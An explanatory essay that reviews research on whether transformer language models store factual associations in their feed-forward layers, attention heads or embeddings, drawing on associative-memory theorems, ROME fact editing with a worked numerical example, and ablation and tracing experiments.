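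The way training stores such memories also doesn't favour either kind of layer. Bietti and colleagues prove that, with fixed embeddings, each step of gradient descent on a single matrix adds outer products of output and input vectors to it. If the model gives "Rome" too low a probability after "Colosseum", the step adds a multiple of $v_{\text{Rome}}\,u_{\text{Colosseum}}^\top$. The proof covers a matrix that feeds directly into the output, and paths through a deep network are more complicated.

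They also found signs of learned memory in a trained attention layer. In their artificial text, each trigger character was always followed by the same character within a sequence, but that following character changed from one sequence to the next. When the triggers stayed the same throughout training, the induction head acted only on them and not on other repeated characters, so its weights had apparently stored which characters call for copying. When the triggers varied, the model had to choose between the character that the induction head retrieved and the one that usually comes next. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layer may use the induction head's output to help make this choice. If so, the feed-forward layer would do some of the selecting, but only among candidates that attention had already brought to its position.

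A matrix on its own can't treat a combination as something new. Given the sum of two vectors, it returns the sum of their separate results:

$$W(u_{\text{France}} + u_{\text{capital}}) = W u_{\text{France}} + W u_{\text{capital}}$$

An OV circuit has this limit once the attention weights are set. A feed-forward layer doesn't, because its activation function lets a hidden unit respond to "France" and "capital" together but to neither alone. Since most facts depend on both a subject and a relation, the limit could be a serious handicap for attention.

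### A theorem about where facts can go

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that attention can overcome the handicap under certain conditions. They first consider single lookups, for which a $d\times d$ matrix can store about $d^2$ associations between random vectors if every input has its own answer, but possibly as few as $d$ if many inputs share answers. A feed-forward layer with $m$ hidden units can store about $md$, as in Garcia and colleagues' construction, so the number of facts either can store is roughly proportional to its number of weights.

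They then consider a Transformer with one attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer. Each prompt contains a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to give the answer at the end. There are $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, so there are $SR$ facts, and no relation has more than $D$ different answers. The embeddings are random, and no two relations share an answer. With high probability, there are weights that answer every prompt correctly if the model meets the conditions in either column below, up to constant and logarithmic factors:

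| Requirement | Facts in attention weights | Facts in feed-forward weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vector length $d$ | At least $\max(R, D)$ | Only logarithmic growth |
| Number of heads × head dimension | At least $S+R$ | At least $S+R$ |
| Hidden units $m$ | None | At least the number of facts with the most common answer |
| Feed-forward parameters $md$ | None | At least $SR$ |

(The feed-forward result also assumes a polynomial activation function of high degree.)

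In the feed-forward version, attention brings the vectors for "France" and "capital" to the last position, and the feed-forward layer maps their sum to "Paris". In the attention-only version, a head writes all the answers that go with "France", such as its capital, president and currency, and a head writes all the capitals from "capital". These outputs are added together, and "Paris" gets the highest score because it is the only answer in both. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for Michael Jordan, the sport and the player similarly both promote "basketball".

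This method depends on the assumption that relations don't share answers. Suppose someone was born in Vienna and died in Paris, and the model also knows of people who died in Vienna. Asked for this person's place of death, the attention-only version would find both cities on both lists. The feed-forward version doesn't need the lists to have only one entry in common, because it assigns an answer to each pair of subject and relation.

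The attention-only version can also need many more parameters than the feed-forward version. With 1,000 people, 10 relations and 200 possible answers for each relation, there are 10,000 facts to store. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the feed-forward version needs about 10,000 feed-forward parameters, whereas the attention-only version needs about $1{,}010 \times 200$, or 202,000 attention parameters. The two counts are similar only when there are at least about as many relations as possible answers per relation. Nichani and colleagues don't prove that attention needs as many parameters as their construction uses, so a smaller one may exist.

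They also trained models on the task to check whether ordinary training finds such solutions. With 32 subjects, 32 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, models with very different mixtures of attention and feed-forward parameters reached nearly 100% accuracy. Over a range of sizes, the number of facts a model could store grew in proportion to its total parameters, which suggests that models used both kinds of layer at once. These settings have more relations than answers per relation, which favors the attention-only method. In every case, the attention layer had to be large enough to pick out the subject and the relation, which the feed-forward layer can't do in its place.

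Nichani and colleagues leave open whether larger models store facts this way. A language model has many layers and learned embeddings, and its training data routinely includes relations that share answers. The theorem removes one argument for the strict division, that attention weights cannot hold facts, but a model with both kinds of layer may still store most facts in one kind.

### Which additions store more

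If both kinds of layer can store facts, one may still do so more cheaply. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, compared them on real text by adding small blocks of weights to a finished model with 160 million parameters. They sorted web documents into 256 groups by topic and trained one block for each group, on 275 billion tokens in total. The original model stayed frozen, and each document used only the block for its group. The blocks came in five types:

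| Type of added memory | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Low-rank change to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ | Where heads attend |
| Low-rank change to $W_V$ and $W_O$ | What heads write |
| Learned keys and values | Adds fixed pairs for attention to read |
| Low-rank change to the feed-forward matrices | How existing memory slots respond and what they write |
| New hidden units | Adds memory slots to the feed-forward layers |

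A low-rank change adds the product of two narrow matrices to an existing matrix, so it needs few parameters. Among blocks of equal size, new hidden units clearly gave the best results at every size tested, both on benchmarks that require specific knowledge and on predicting Wikipedia text. Low-rank changes to the feed-forward matrices usually did better than those to attention.

The new hidden units performed better than the learned key–value pairs, even though there were fewer of them. In this model, a hidden unit takes three vectors of 512 numbers and a learned key–value pair takes two vectors of 384, so the same number of parameters gives twice as many pairs as units.

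Pouransari and colleagues then checked that the feed-forward blocks stored knowledge about particular topics and didn't just make the model bigger. Blocks totalling 18 million parameters per document raised the average score on the knowledge benchmarks from 34.1% to 39.2%. A block of the same size that didn't vary with the topic raised it only to 34.7%.

The comparison may still be unfair to attention. The learned keys and values had a separate softmax from the prompt's, which worked less well than a joint softmax in Sukhbaatar and colleagues' experiments. The frozen model had also been trained with ordinary feed-forward layers, so its later layers had already learned to use their outputs, while its attention queries had only been trained to match keys from the prompt. Some of the feed-forward advantage may therefore come from this earlier training, and a model trained from scratch with both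 kinds of memory could give a different result.

Even taken at face value, the result is about how much each kind of weight stores for its size. That would favor storing most facts in feed-forward layers during training, but it doesn't imply that attention layers would store none.

Lu and colleagues report a similar advantage for models that store information about a book while reading it. Models with added hidden units predicted the text about as well as models with low-rank changes to all the attention and feed-forward matrices, with at most a quarter as many added parameters. However, the new units started with input weights copied from the model's most active existing units, and this starting point may explain the smaller number of parameters as much as the type of layer does.

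## Whether facts are stored only in feed-forward weights

Nichani and colleagues' theorem shows that attention weights can store facts, but not where a trained language model stores them. Experiments suggest that feed-forward weights store a large share, and that attention heads and the embedding matrix probably store some as well. The size of the feed-forward share is uncertain, partly because many experiments measure activations rather than weights. When causal tracing shows that feed-forward outputs at "Needle" carry information about Seattle, the link to Seattle may come from those layers' own weights, or the layers may have amplified something that an earlier layer or the embedding supplied.

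If only feed-forward weights store facts, no attention head should contain a link from the Space Needle to Seattle. Changing a head's weights could alter where it attends or what it copies, but it shouldn't make the model place the Space Needle in a different city however the prompt is worded. If attention weights also store facts, some heads' OV circuits should turn a subject into one of its attributes. Under both views, a researcher could change a fact by editing a feed-forward layer, so a successful edit is evidence for the feed-forward-only view only if a comparable edit to attention fails.

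### Rewriting a fact in one matrix

After their tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues tested the weights with rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes one fact by changing the output matrix $W$ of a single feed-forward layer. In the memory-slot account, each hidden unit has its own key and value, but in ROME a key $k$ is the whole pattern of activation across the hidden units, and its value $v$ is the vector that the layer outputs for that pattern. The matrix stores a pair if $Wk \approx v$.

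To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It finds the key $k_*$ by running the model on texts that end in "Space Needle", recording the hidden units' activations at "Needle", and averaging them. The texts begin with 50 different short openings, so that the key doesn't depend on one context.
2. It finds the value $v_*$ by gradient descent, searching for an output at "Needle" that makes the model predict "Paris". A second term in the objective keeps the predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing. No weights change in this step.
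3. It replaces $W$ with a matrix $\hat W$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible.

With the existing keys as the columns of $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$, the third step minimises $\|\hat W K - V\|^2$ subject to $\hat W k_* = v_*$. If $W$ was already the best fit to the old pairs, a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ gives

$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top, \qquad C = KK^\top$$

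and therefore

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The numerator is the desired output minus the current one. The matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, measures how strongly the hidden units respond to ordinary text, separately and together. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shifts the change towards patterns that ordinary text rarely produces. The added matrix has rank one because it is a column times a row.

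For a small example, take a layer with two hidden units and an output of two numbers, where the first number favours "Seattle" and the second "Paris". The first unit is active much more often in ordinary text:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

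At present $Wk_* = (2, 0)$, so the layer favours Seattle. Here $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, and its dot product with $k_*$ is 1.25. This gives $\Lambda = (-2, 2)/1.25 = (-1.6, 1.6)$, and

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-0.4 & -1.6\\ 0.4 & 1.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & -0.6\\ 0.4 & 1.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, activates only the first unit. The last column of this table shows the same edit with $C$ replaced by the identity matrix:

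| Subject | Key | Original output | After the edit | After an edit that ignores $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Pike Place Market | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0, 1) |

Both edits change the Space Needle's stored location to Paris, but the one that ignores $C$ also changes the market's to Paris. The edit that uses $C$ still weakens the market's link to Seattle, because the two keys overlap.

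Meng and colleagues tested real edits on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements that they wrote for the purpose. Generalisation is the share of rephrased prompts on which the edited model prefers the new answer to the old one. Specificity is the share of prompts about related subjects on which it still prefers the old answer, which remains correct for them. They ran 7,500 edits on GPT-2 XL and 2,000 on GPT-J:

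| Method | GPT-2 XL: generalisation | GPT-2 XL: specificity | GPT-J: generalisation | GPT-J: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.7% | 78.1% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| ROME | 96.4% | 75.4% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 87.9% | 40.4% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 48.7% | 70.3% | 47.9% | 78.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning spread the new answer to subjects it shouldn't have affected, and the limited version often failed when the prompt was reworded. ROME avoided both problems. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, but it still gave physics as Robert Millikan's field.

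The scores count only which of two answers is more probable, so they hide some weakness in the edits. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer led the old one by an average of 98 percentage points on the original prompts, but by only 63 on rephrased prompts. An edit also works in only one direction, so Meng and colleagues would need a second edit to change the model's answer when the prompt names Seattle and asks for its iconic landmark. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that repeated ROME edits can make a model collapse, and that a repaired version still degrades slowly as edits add up.

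To test whether facts could be edited as well through attention weights, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices of every head in one late layer of GPT-2 XL to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model gave the new location in response to the original prompt. But when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it called the tower a symbol of France and mentioned Paris. After an edit with ROME, the model called the tower the symbol of Rome and placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica.

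This contrast fits the memory view, but the two edits differ in more than the kind of weight they change. The attention edit used limited fine-tuning, a method that also generalised poorly in the main comparison. It targeted layer 33, where attention delivers the answer, whereas ROME targeted an earlier layer. It also left the heads' output matrices $W_O$ unchanged. A rank-one edit to an early OV circuit would have been a closer match to ROME.

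The mathematics behind ROME isn't specific to feed-forward layers either. Any matrix that multiplies a vector can serve as this kind of memory, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) relies on this to apply ROME to several matrices in Mamba, an architecture without attention. ROME's success therefore shows that a feed-forward matrix can take in a new fact that the rest of the model will use, but it doesn't show whether the old fact was stored in that matrix.

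### What a successful edit proves

*Memory in Large Language Models* credits Meng and colleagues as the first to prove that models store facts in local, editable modules. They had some reason to interpret their edits this way. When they tried ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, it worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, with generalisation peaking at layer 18. Causal tracing had found the largest feed-forward effect at nearly the same place, but both results are averages over many facts.

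In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared tracing with editing fact by fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one through the feed-forward layers, restoring five layers at a time. For many facts, the tracing effect was largest outside layers 4 to 9, the usual targets for edits, and sometimes as late as layers 16 to 20. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. If editing works by replacing what a layer stores, it should work best where the tracing effect is largest.

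It didn't. At layer 6, the default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Hase and colleagues measured success by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability an edit achieved, and then calculated how much of the variation in success they could predict:

| Information used for the prediction | Share of variation explained |
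|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

A ceiling effect may account for part of this. ROME achieved over 96% of the possible increase at every layer tested except the last, so its results varied little between layers, leaving few differences for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found similar results when they measured generalisation or specificity instead, when they used GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by zeroing activations.

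They also changed the goal of the edit, since writing a new fact might not require finding the old one. Erasing a fact seems more likely to depend on where it is stored. When they edited the model to make "Spain" less probable as the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, tracing still gave almost no guidance on which layer to edit. Across all their goals and editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

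The clearest positive relationship appeared in a task modeled on causal tracing, in which Hase and colleagues added noise to the subject and fine-tuned the model to give the right answer anyway. Even there, tracing results explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer alone.

These results show that changing a fact by editing a layer does not prove that the layer stored the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information from other layers. The residual stream is a sum, so an edit at layer 6 may add enough in favour of "Paris" to outweigh what layers 16 to 20 add in favour of "Seattle", even if the weights in those layers are unchanged. They sum up by saying that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so.

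This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle feed-forward layer could hold any fact. But later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues cited a study in which exchanging layers hardly changed a model's behaviour, while Hase and colleagues cited another in which rearranging layers did great damage. Hase and colleagues left the question open.

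Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing shows where activations carry factual information, and that it helped reveal the role of feed-forward layers at the subject's last token. They argue that finding the best place to intervene is a different problem. Because their experiments compared feed-forward layers only with one another, the missing correlation between tracing results and editing success is not evidence that attention layers store facts. It removes one argument for placing a fact in a particular feed-forward layer, and some of the support that editing seemed to give the broader view of feed-forward layers as memory.

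In response, Geva and colleagues (2023) studied how models retrieve facts rather than where they store them. They took the mismatch between tracing and editing as a sign of how little researchers understood about how models form factual predictions. They found that early feed-forward layers add information about the subject over a long stretch of the network, which makes the mismatch less surprising, since a fact that builds up gradually has no single layer to edit. They also looked for facts outside the feed-forward weights.

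### Facts in attention heads and embeddings

To look for facts in heads, Geva and colleagues used nearly the same product that Elhage and colleagues had used to test for copying:

$$G = E^\top W_{OV}\, E$$

Here $E$ holds the token embeddings. The entries of $G$ for a token in the subject's name show which tokens the head would promote if it attended to that token's embedding. An extraction is an attention output whose top token was the model's answer. For each extraction, the researchers checked whether that answer was among the ten tokens that some head linked most strongly to any part of the subject's name.

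An attention head's weights contained the link between the subject and its attribute in 30.2% of the cases examined for GPT-2 XL and 39.3% for GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the most frequent heads contained hundreds of them. The calculation starts from raw embeddings, so no feed-forward layer could have supplied the links. This is the most direct evidence that attention weights contain factual associations.

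However, a link in $G$ may play no part in the actual prediction, because when the model runs, these heads read vectors that dozens of earlier layers have changed. The test also accepts a match from any head and any token of the name, so some matches may be accidental. And a head that only copies tends to promote tokens with embeddings similar to that of the copied token. If a company and its best-known product have similar embeddings, such a head will appear to store the fact that the company makes the product.

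The embeddings themselves contain some factual information. Geva and colleagues found that their attributes rate, measured for the best token in each name, averaged 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J, compared with nearly 50% for the enriched vectors in GPT-2 XL's upper layers. The tokens in a name such as "Microsoft Office" carry a good deal of information about it before any attention or feed-forward layer has run.

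### Answers as sums of partial evidence

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined what heads contribute while a model is answering. They worked mainly with Pythia 2.8B and prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so they could split its effect on the answer's score by source. If $w_o$ is the output matrix's vector for the answer $o$, the part that a head at the final position $i$ takes from a group of positions $P$ is

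$$\sum_{j\in P} a_{ij}\; w_o\cdot (W_{OV}\,h_j)$$

They calculated this separately for the subject tokens and the relation tokens. A head counts as a subject head if its average subject part is more than ten times its relation part, and as a relation head if the ratio is reversed. All other heads count as mixed.

| Component | What it takes its contribution from | What it promotes at the final position |
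|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "The Colosseum" | Attributes of the subject, such as Italy or Rome |
| Relation heads | "is in the country of" | Many countries, with no preference for Italy |
| Mixed heads | Both | Many countries, with a preference for Italy |
| Feed-forward layers | The vector at the final position | Many countries, among other things |

The model answers "Italy" because the subject and the relation both support that answer, as in Nichani and colleagues' attention-only construction. No single component needs to rank the correct answer first.

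The subject heads also make errors by promoting facts irrelevant to the prompt. One of them promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". It would not do this if the relation directed attention precisely, and the other components have to outweigh its contribution. Chughtai and colleagues point out that this explains why irrelevant facts about the subject often rank near the top of the model's predictions.

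Activation patching suggested that the output of relation heads hardly depends on the subject, since patching the strongest few didn't reduce performance on average. Preliminary results indicated that the output depends more on the subject in larger models. The dataset was small and hand-written, and it included prompts if the correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions. Chughtai and colleagues found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia, though they studied those models only briefly.

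This is good evidence that attention heads do more than deliver one finished answer, but it is weaker evidence about where facts are stored. A subject head reads the vector at the end of the name after feed-forward layers have enriched it. The head may have learned to pick out the part of that vector that represents basketball, in which case the link between Jordan and basketball is stored in the earlier layers. Chughtai and colleagues therefore show that the model uses the heads' output, but not where the associations came from. Geva and colleagues' test does find associations in the weights of heads, though it doesn't show that the model uses them.

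*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* is similarly limited in what it can show. It trained simple linear classifiers to identify which relation a model was using, such as "child of" or "crosses the river", just before the model named the answer. With five relations to choose from and five examples of each, classifiers that read the separate contributions of attention heads were right 90% to 91% of the time in three Llama models and one Qwen model. Classifiers that read the attention layers' combined output were right 75% to 87% of the time.

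When the classifiers were given only what the heads brought from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to about 65%, compared with 20% for guessing. Most of the information about the relation therefore seems to come from elsewhere in the prompt and through many heads, which fits the additive account. Passing the heads' contributions through the next feed-forward layer didn't make the relation any easier to identify. But a classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use, and identifying the relation doesn't show which weights supplied the answer.

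### Do some models rely on attention instead?

Most of these experiments used GPT-2, GPT-J or Pythia. The larger effect of early attention that Choe and colleagues found in Qwen-based models could mean that those models keep more of their facts in attention weights. The severing test points the other way. These are the results for the layers where the tracing effect was most concentrated:

| Model | Larger early tracing effect | Effect lost by severing attention | Effect lost by severing feed-forward layers |
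|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Feed-forward | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Feed-forward | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Attention | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Attention | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, the Qwen-based models depend on feed-forward layers about as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues argue that the test understates the role of attention, because information can bypass a severed attention layer. They trust their knockout test more. In that test, they zero the layers' outputs and count how many top-ranked words still relate to the subject. In most Qwen models, this count dropped markedly when they knocked out early attention layers.

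The knockout results vary even within model families, however. Llama 3.1 8B did worst without its early feed-forward layers, but Llama 3.2 3B did worst without its early attention layers. One 14-billion-parameter model based on Qwen needed both, and a 7-billion-parameter one gave inconsistent results. Zeroing early layers is also a drastic intervention, because every later layer then receives a vector unlike those it received in training.

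Gathering the parts of the subject's name can't be the only reason early attention matters in these models. When Choe and colleagues tested 100 facts whose subject is a single token, the Qwen-based models still showed the stronger early attention effect. With a one-token subject, early attention can still transform the subject's own vector or combine it with the words before it, and it may add facts in the process. The severing results suggest that most of what it does still has to pass through feed-forward layers to affect the answer.

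Choe and colleagues couldn't find a cause for the difference between the two groups in the models' design. Neither the width of the feed-forward layers nor the number of attention heads separates the groups. Llama 3 models share key and value matrices between heads, as Qwen models do, and have a vocabulary of similar size, yet Llama 3.2 1B behaves like GPT-2 XL in these tests. The Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on its own model's outputs mostly kept their original patterns, so this retraining doesn't seem to have moved the facts.

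Choe and colleagues recommend that methods for editing facts in Qwen models target attention layers more than feed-forward layers. They didn't test this by editing the models, and given Hase and colleagues' results, the best place to edit may not be where tracing shows the largest effect.

A more recent comparison found a clear lead for feed-forward layers further up the network. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly, set the outputs of seven consecutive layers of one kind to zero, and measured how far the log probability of the right answer fell. They then moved the window up four layers at a time. These are the results of their comparison between kinds of layer:

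| Outputs set to zero | Fall in the answer's log probability | Typical reduction in its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | By a factor of about 15,000 |
| Attention | 3.86 | By a factor of about 50 |
| Both | 8.44 | By a factor of about 4,600 |

Attention matters for recalling facts, though far less than the feed-forward layers. Both kinds of ablation also hurt predictions of factual words much more than predictions of function words such as "the", so the damage wasn't just a general loss of fluency.

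If the two kinds of layer made separate contributions, removing both (the last row) should have produced a fall of about 13.4, but the fall was smaller than from removing the feed-forward layers alone. A possible reason is that skipping seven whole layers leaves the residual stream as it was, while removing only the feed-forward outputs leaves attention outputs that later layers can't use properly, so some of the 9.59 fall may come from disruption rather than lost facts. The measure also doesn't track stored truths very closely. In false answers, Ryu and colleagues found unusually large falls more often for the hallucinated words than for the other words.

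Ryu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B for their main analysis of feed-forward layers. Removing layers 12 to 18 did the most damage in Llama and Qwen, though the effect in Qwen was more spread out. In Mistral, removing layers 20 to 26 did the most damage. They searched only from layer 8 upwards because they assumed that earlier layers mainly process language in general. This search would have missed the fourth layer, where the attention effect was concentrated in the Qwen-based models that Choe and colleagues examined most closely.

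## Whether feed-forward layers look facts up or compute

Even if feed-forward weights store most facts, a feed-forward layer that helps to recall a fact might either look it up or perform a general operation on a vector that already contains the answer. One way to distinguish these possibilities is to test the model on new facts. If the layer looks facts up, its weights have to change before the model can use a new one, just as a phone book needs a new entry for someone who has just moved in. A layer that performs a general operation can keep its old weights, as long as another part of the model supplies the fact.

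### Knowledge neurons

The most literal version of the lookup idea gives each fact a handful of hidden units. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for such units in BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. It has 12 layers with 3,072 hidden units each. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, they raised one unit's activation in small steps from zero to its normal value $\bar w$ and added up the effect on the probability $P$ of "Dublin":

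$$\text{score} = \bar w\int_0^1 P'(\alpha\bar w)\,d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so a unit's score is how much the answer's probability would drop if only that unit's activation were set to zero.

High-scoring units might also deal with grammar or common words. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues compared about nine wordings of each fact and kept only the units that scored highly across many of them. They adjusted the cut-off until they kept an average of two to five units per fact, so their figure of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact doesn't measure how many units a fact needs.

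| Intervention | Knowledge neurons | Comparison units |
|---|---|---|
| Set activations to zero | Answer's probability falls by 29% | Falls by 1.5% |
| Double the activations | Rises by 31% | Falls by 1.3% |
| Rewrite the values to favour a new answer | New answer ranks first in 34% of cases | 0% |

(The comparison units are the most active ones in the first two rows and random ones in the third.)

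The first two results follow partly from the selection method, because Dai and colleagues chose the units for their effect on the answer's probability. The third could occur even if no unit had stored the old fact, because the edit added eight times the new answer's embedding to each value, which should have some effect through any unit that is active when the model processes the question.

On new text, the units seem to respond to the relation as well as to the two names. The units for the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital averaged an activation of 6.36 on a sentence about a trip to Dublin, "the capital and largest city of Ireland", but only 1.27 on one that called Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland. Some units may respond mainly to the relation, since pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 units on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations.

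Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used the same method to study whether a noun goes with "this" and "that" or with "these" and "those", which is a matter of grammar rather than a fact about the world. In BERT, they found one unit for the singular and one for the plural. Silencing the plural unit also made "both" and "several" less likely, although neither word was used in the search. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can precede a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but usually precedes a plural one. Niu and colleagues infer that the unit tracks which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar.

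Silencing these units reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of sentences. Niu and colleagues cite tests on facts in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded 1.7% to 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME and found that its edits work in only one direction. After an edit changed the capital of Canada to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

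This is a good objection to the word "knowledge", but a weaker one to the idea of lookup. A lookup table would also fail on reversed questions and synonyms, just as it is hard to find a name from a number in a phone book, which also has no entries for nicknames. The plural unit is harder to explain as lookup, because it serves plural nouns in general and so behaves more like a rule than an entry for one item.

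### A feed-forward layer that only selects

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can recall facts without storing any of them in its feed-forward layer. The paper's task has $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, and each relation pairs every subject with a different answer from a shared list of $N$. A one-layer model reads a subject and a relation and must give the answer.

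In their construction, the subject's embedding already holds all $R$ of its answers side by side. Suppose relation 1 is place of birth, relation 2 is place of death, and the vectors for three cities are

$$\text{Vienna} = (1, 1), \qquad \text{Paris} = (1, -1), \qquad \text{London} = (-1, 1)$$

Someone who was born in Vienna and died in Paris has the embedding $(1, 1, 1, -1, 0)$, and relation $j$ has the embedding $(0, 0, 0, 0, j)$. Attention adds the two, so the feed-forward layer receives $(1, 1, 1, -1, j)$. It processes each block of the vector separately. If block $\ell$ holds the city vector $v_\ell$, the layer computes

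$$\text{ReLU}(v_\ell - p_\ell) - \text{ReLU}(-v_\ell - p_\ell), \qquad p_\ell = 2\,|j-\ell|$$

where it subtracts the penalty $p_\ell$ from every entry. For the block that the question asks about, the penalty is zero and the formula returns $v_\ell$ unchanged. For any other block, the penalty is at least 2, so both ReLUs receive negative numbers and give zero. The layer then adds up the blocks:

| Question | Birth block | Death block | Output |
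|---|---|---|---|
| Where born? ($j=1$) | Penalty 0, gives (1, 1) | Penalty 2, gives (0, 0) | (1, 1), Vienna |
| Where died? ($j=2$) | Penalty 2, gives (0, 0) | Penalty 0, gives (1, −1) | (1, −1), Paris |

The feed-forward weights don't store any cities or people. The same weights give the right answers for someone who was born in London and died in Vienna, whose embedding is $(-1, 1, 1, 1, 0)$. The method also works when relations share answers, a case that Nichani and colleagues' theorem had to exclude. Ravfogel and colleagues show that $R$ attention heads could do the selecting instead of the feed-forward layer.

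Each block must be long enough to keep $N$ answers apart. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that there are suitable vectors with $6\log_2 N$ entries of 1 or −1. The dot product of each vector with itself is $6\log_2 N$, and with any other it is at most $4.5\log_2 N$, so the right answer always scores highest. The embedding then has length

$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1$$

With two relations and 4,096 subjects, this is 145 numbers, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 12. However, the embedding matrix has a row for every subject, so its size still grows as $NR\log N$. The model does look the facts up, when it fetches the subject's embedding in the first step.

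To see whether training finds this solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Models with learned embeddings memorised up to 16 relations with vectors of 128 numbers. When the subjects' embeddings stayed fixed at random values, memorising 16 relations required vectors of 512 numbers, because the facts had to be stored in the other weights. A simple linear map for each relation could read the answers off the subjects' embeddings almost perfectly when the embeddings were learned, but did no better than chance when they were random.

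To test new facts, they froze a trained model, drew new random answers for every subject, and calculated embeddings from which the existing linear maps would decode those answers. The frozen feed-forward layer reached substantial accuracy on the new facts. A table of the old facts would have scored at chance, as the models trained with random embeddings nearly did. The same architecture can therefore learn either method, depending on whether training can change the embeddings.

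This experiment is the reverse of the swap by Garcia and colleagues, who changed what a model knew by replacing only its feed-forward layer. Each team put the new facts in the part of the model where it had reason to think facts were stored. The results show that both designs can work, but not which one large language models resemble.

The two designs also make different mistakes when the vectors are too short. With 16 relations and learned embeddings of 48 numbers, the model answered 59% of questions correctly. In 84% of its errors, it gave the right subject's answer to a different question, such as place of birth instead of place of death. With random embeddings and similar accuracy, the share was 39%. Both shares are far above the 0.4% expected by chance, so errors of this kind aren't enough to tell which design a model uses.

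### From one layer to many

A large model usually splits a name like "Space Needle" into several tokens, so no single embedding can hold the landmark's attributes. If a later layer selects from a vector that contains those attributes, earlier layers must have put them there.

Ravfogel and colleagues checked whether such vectors exist in five pretrained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each relation, they trained a linear map from the subject's vector to the output vector of the answer's first token, and tested it on other subjects. They scored the maps by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. For facts about people, the average score was 0.44 at the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. They also tested facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that each model could recall. The right token ranked first for 53% to 55%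 of these, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

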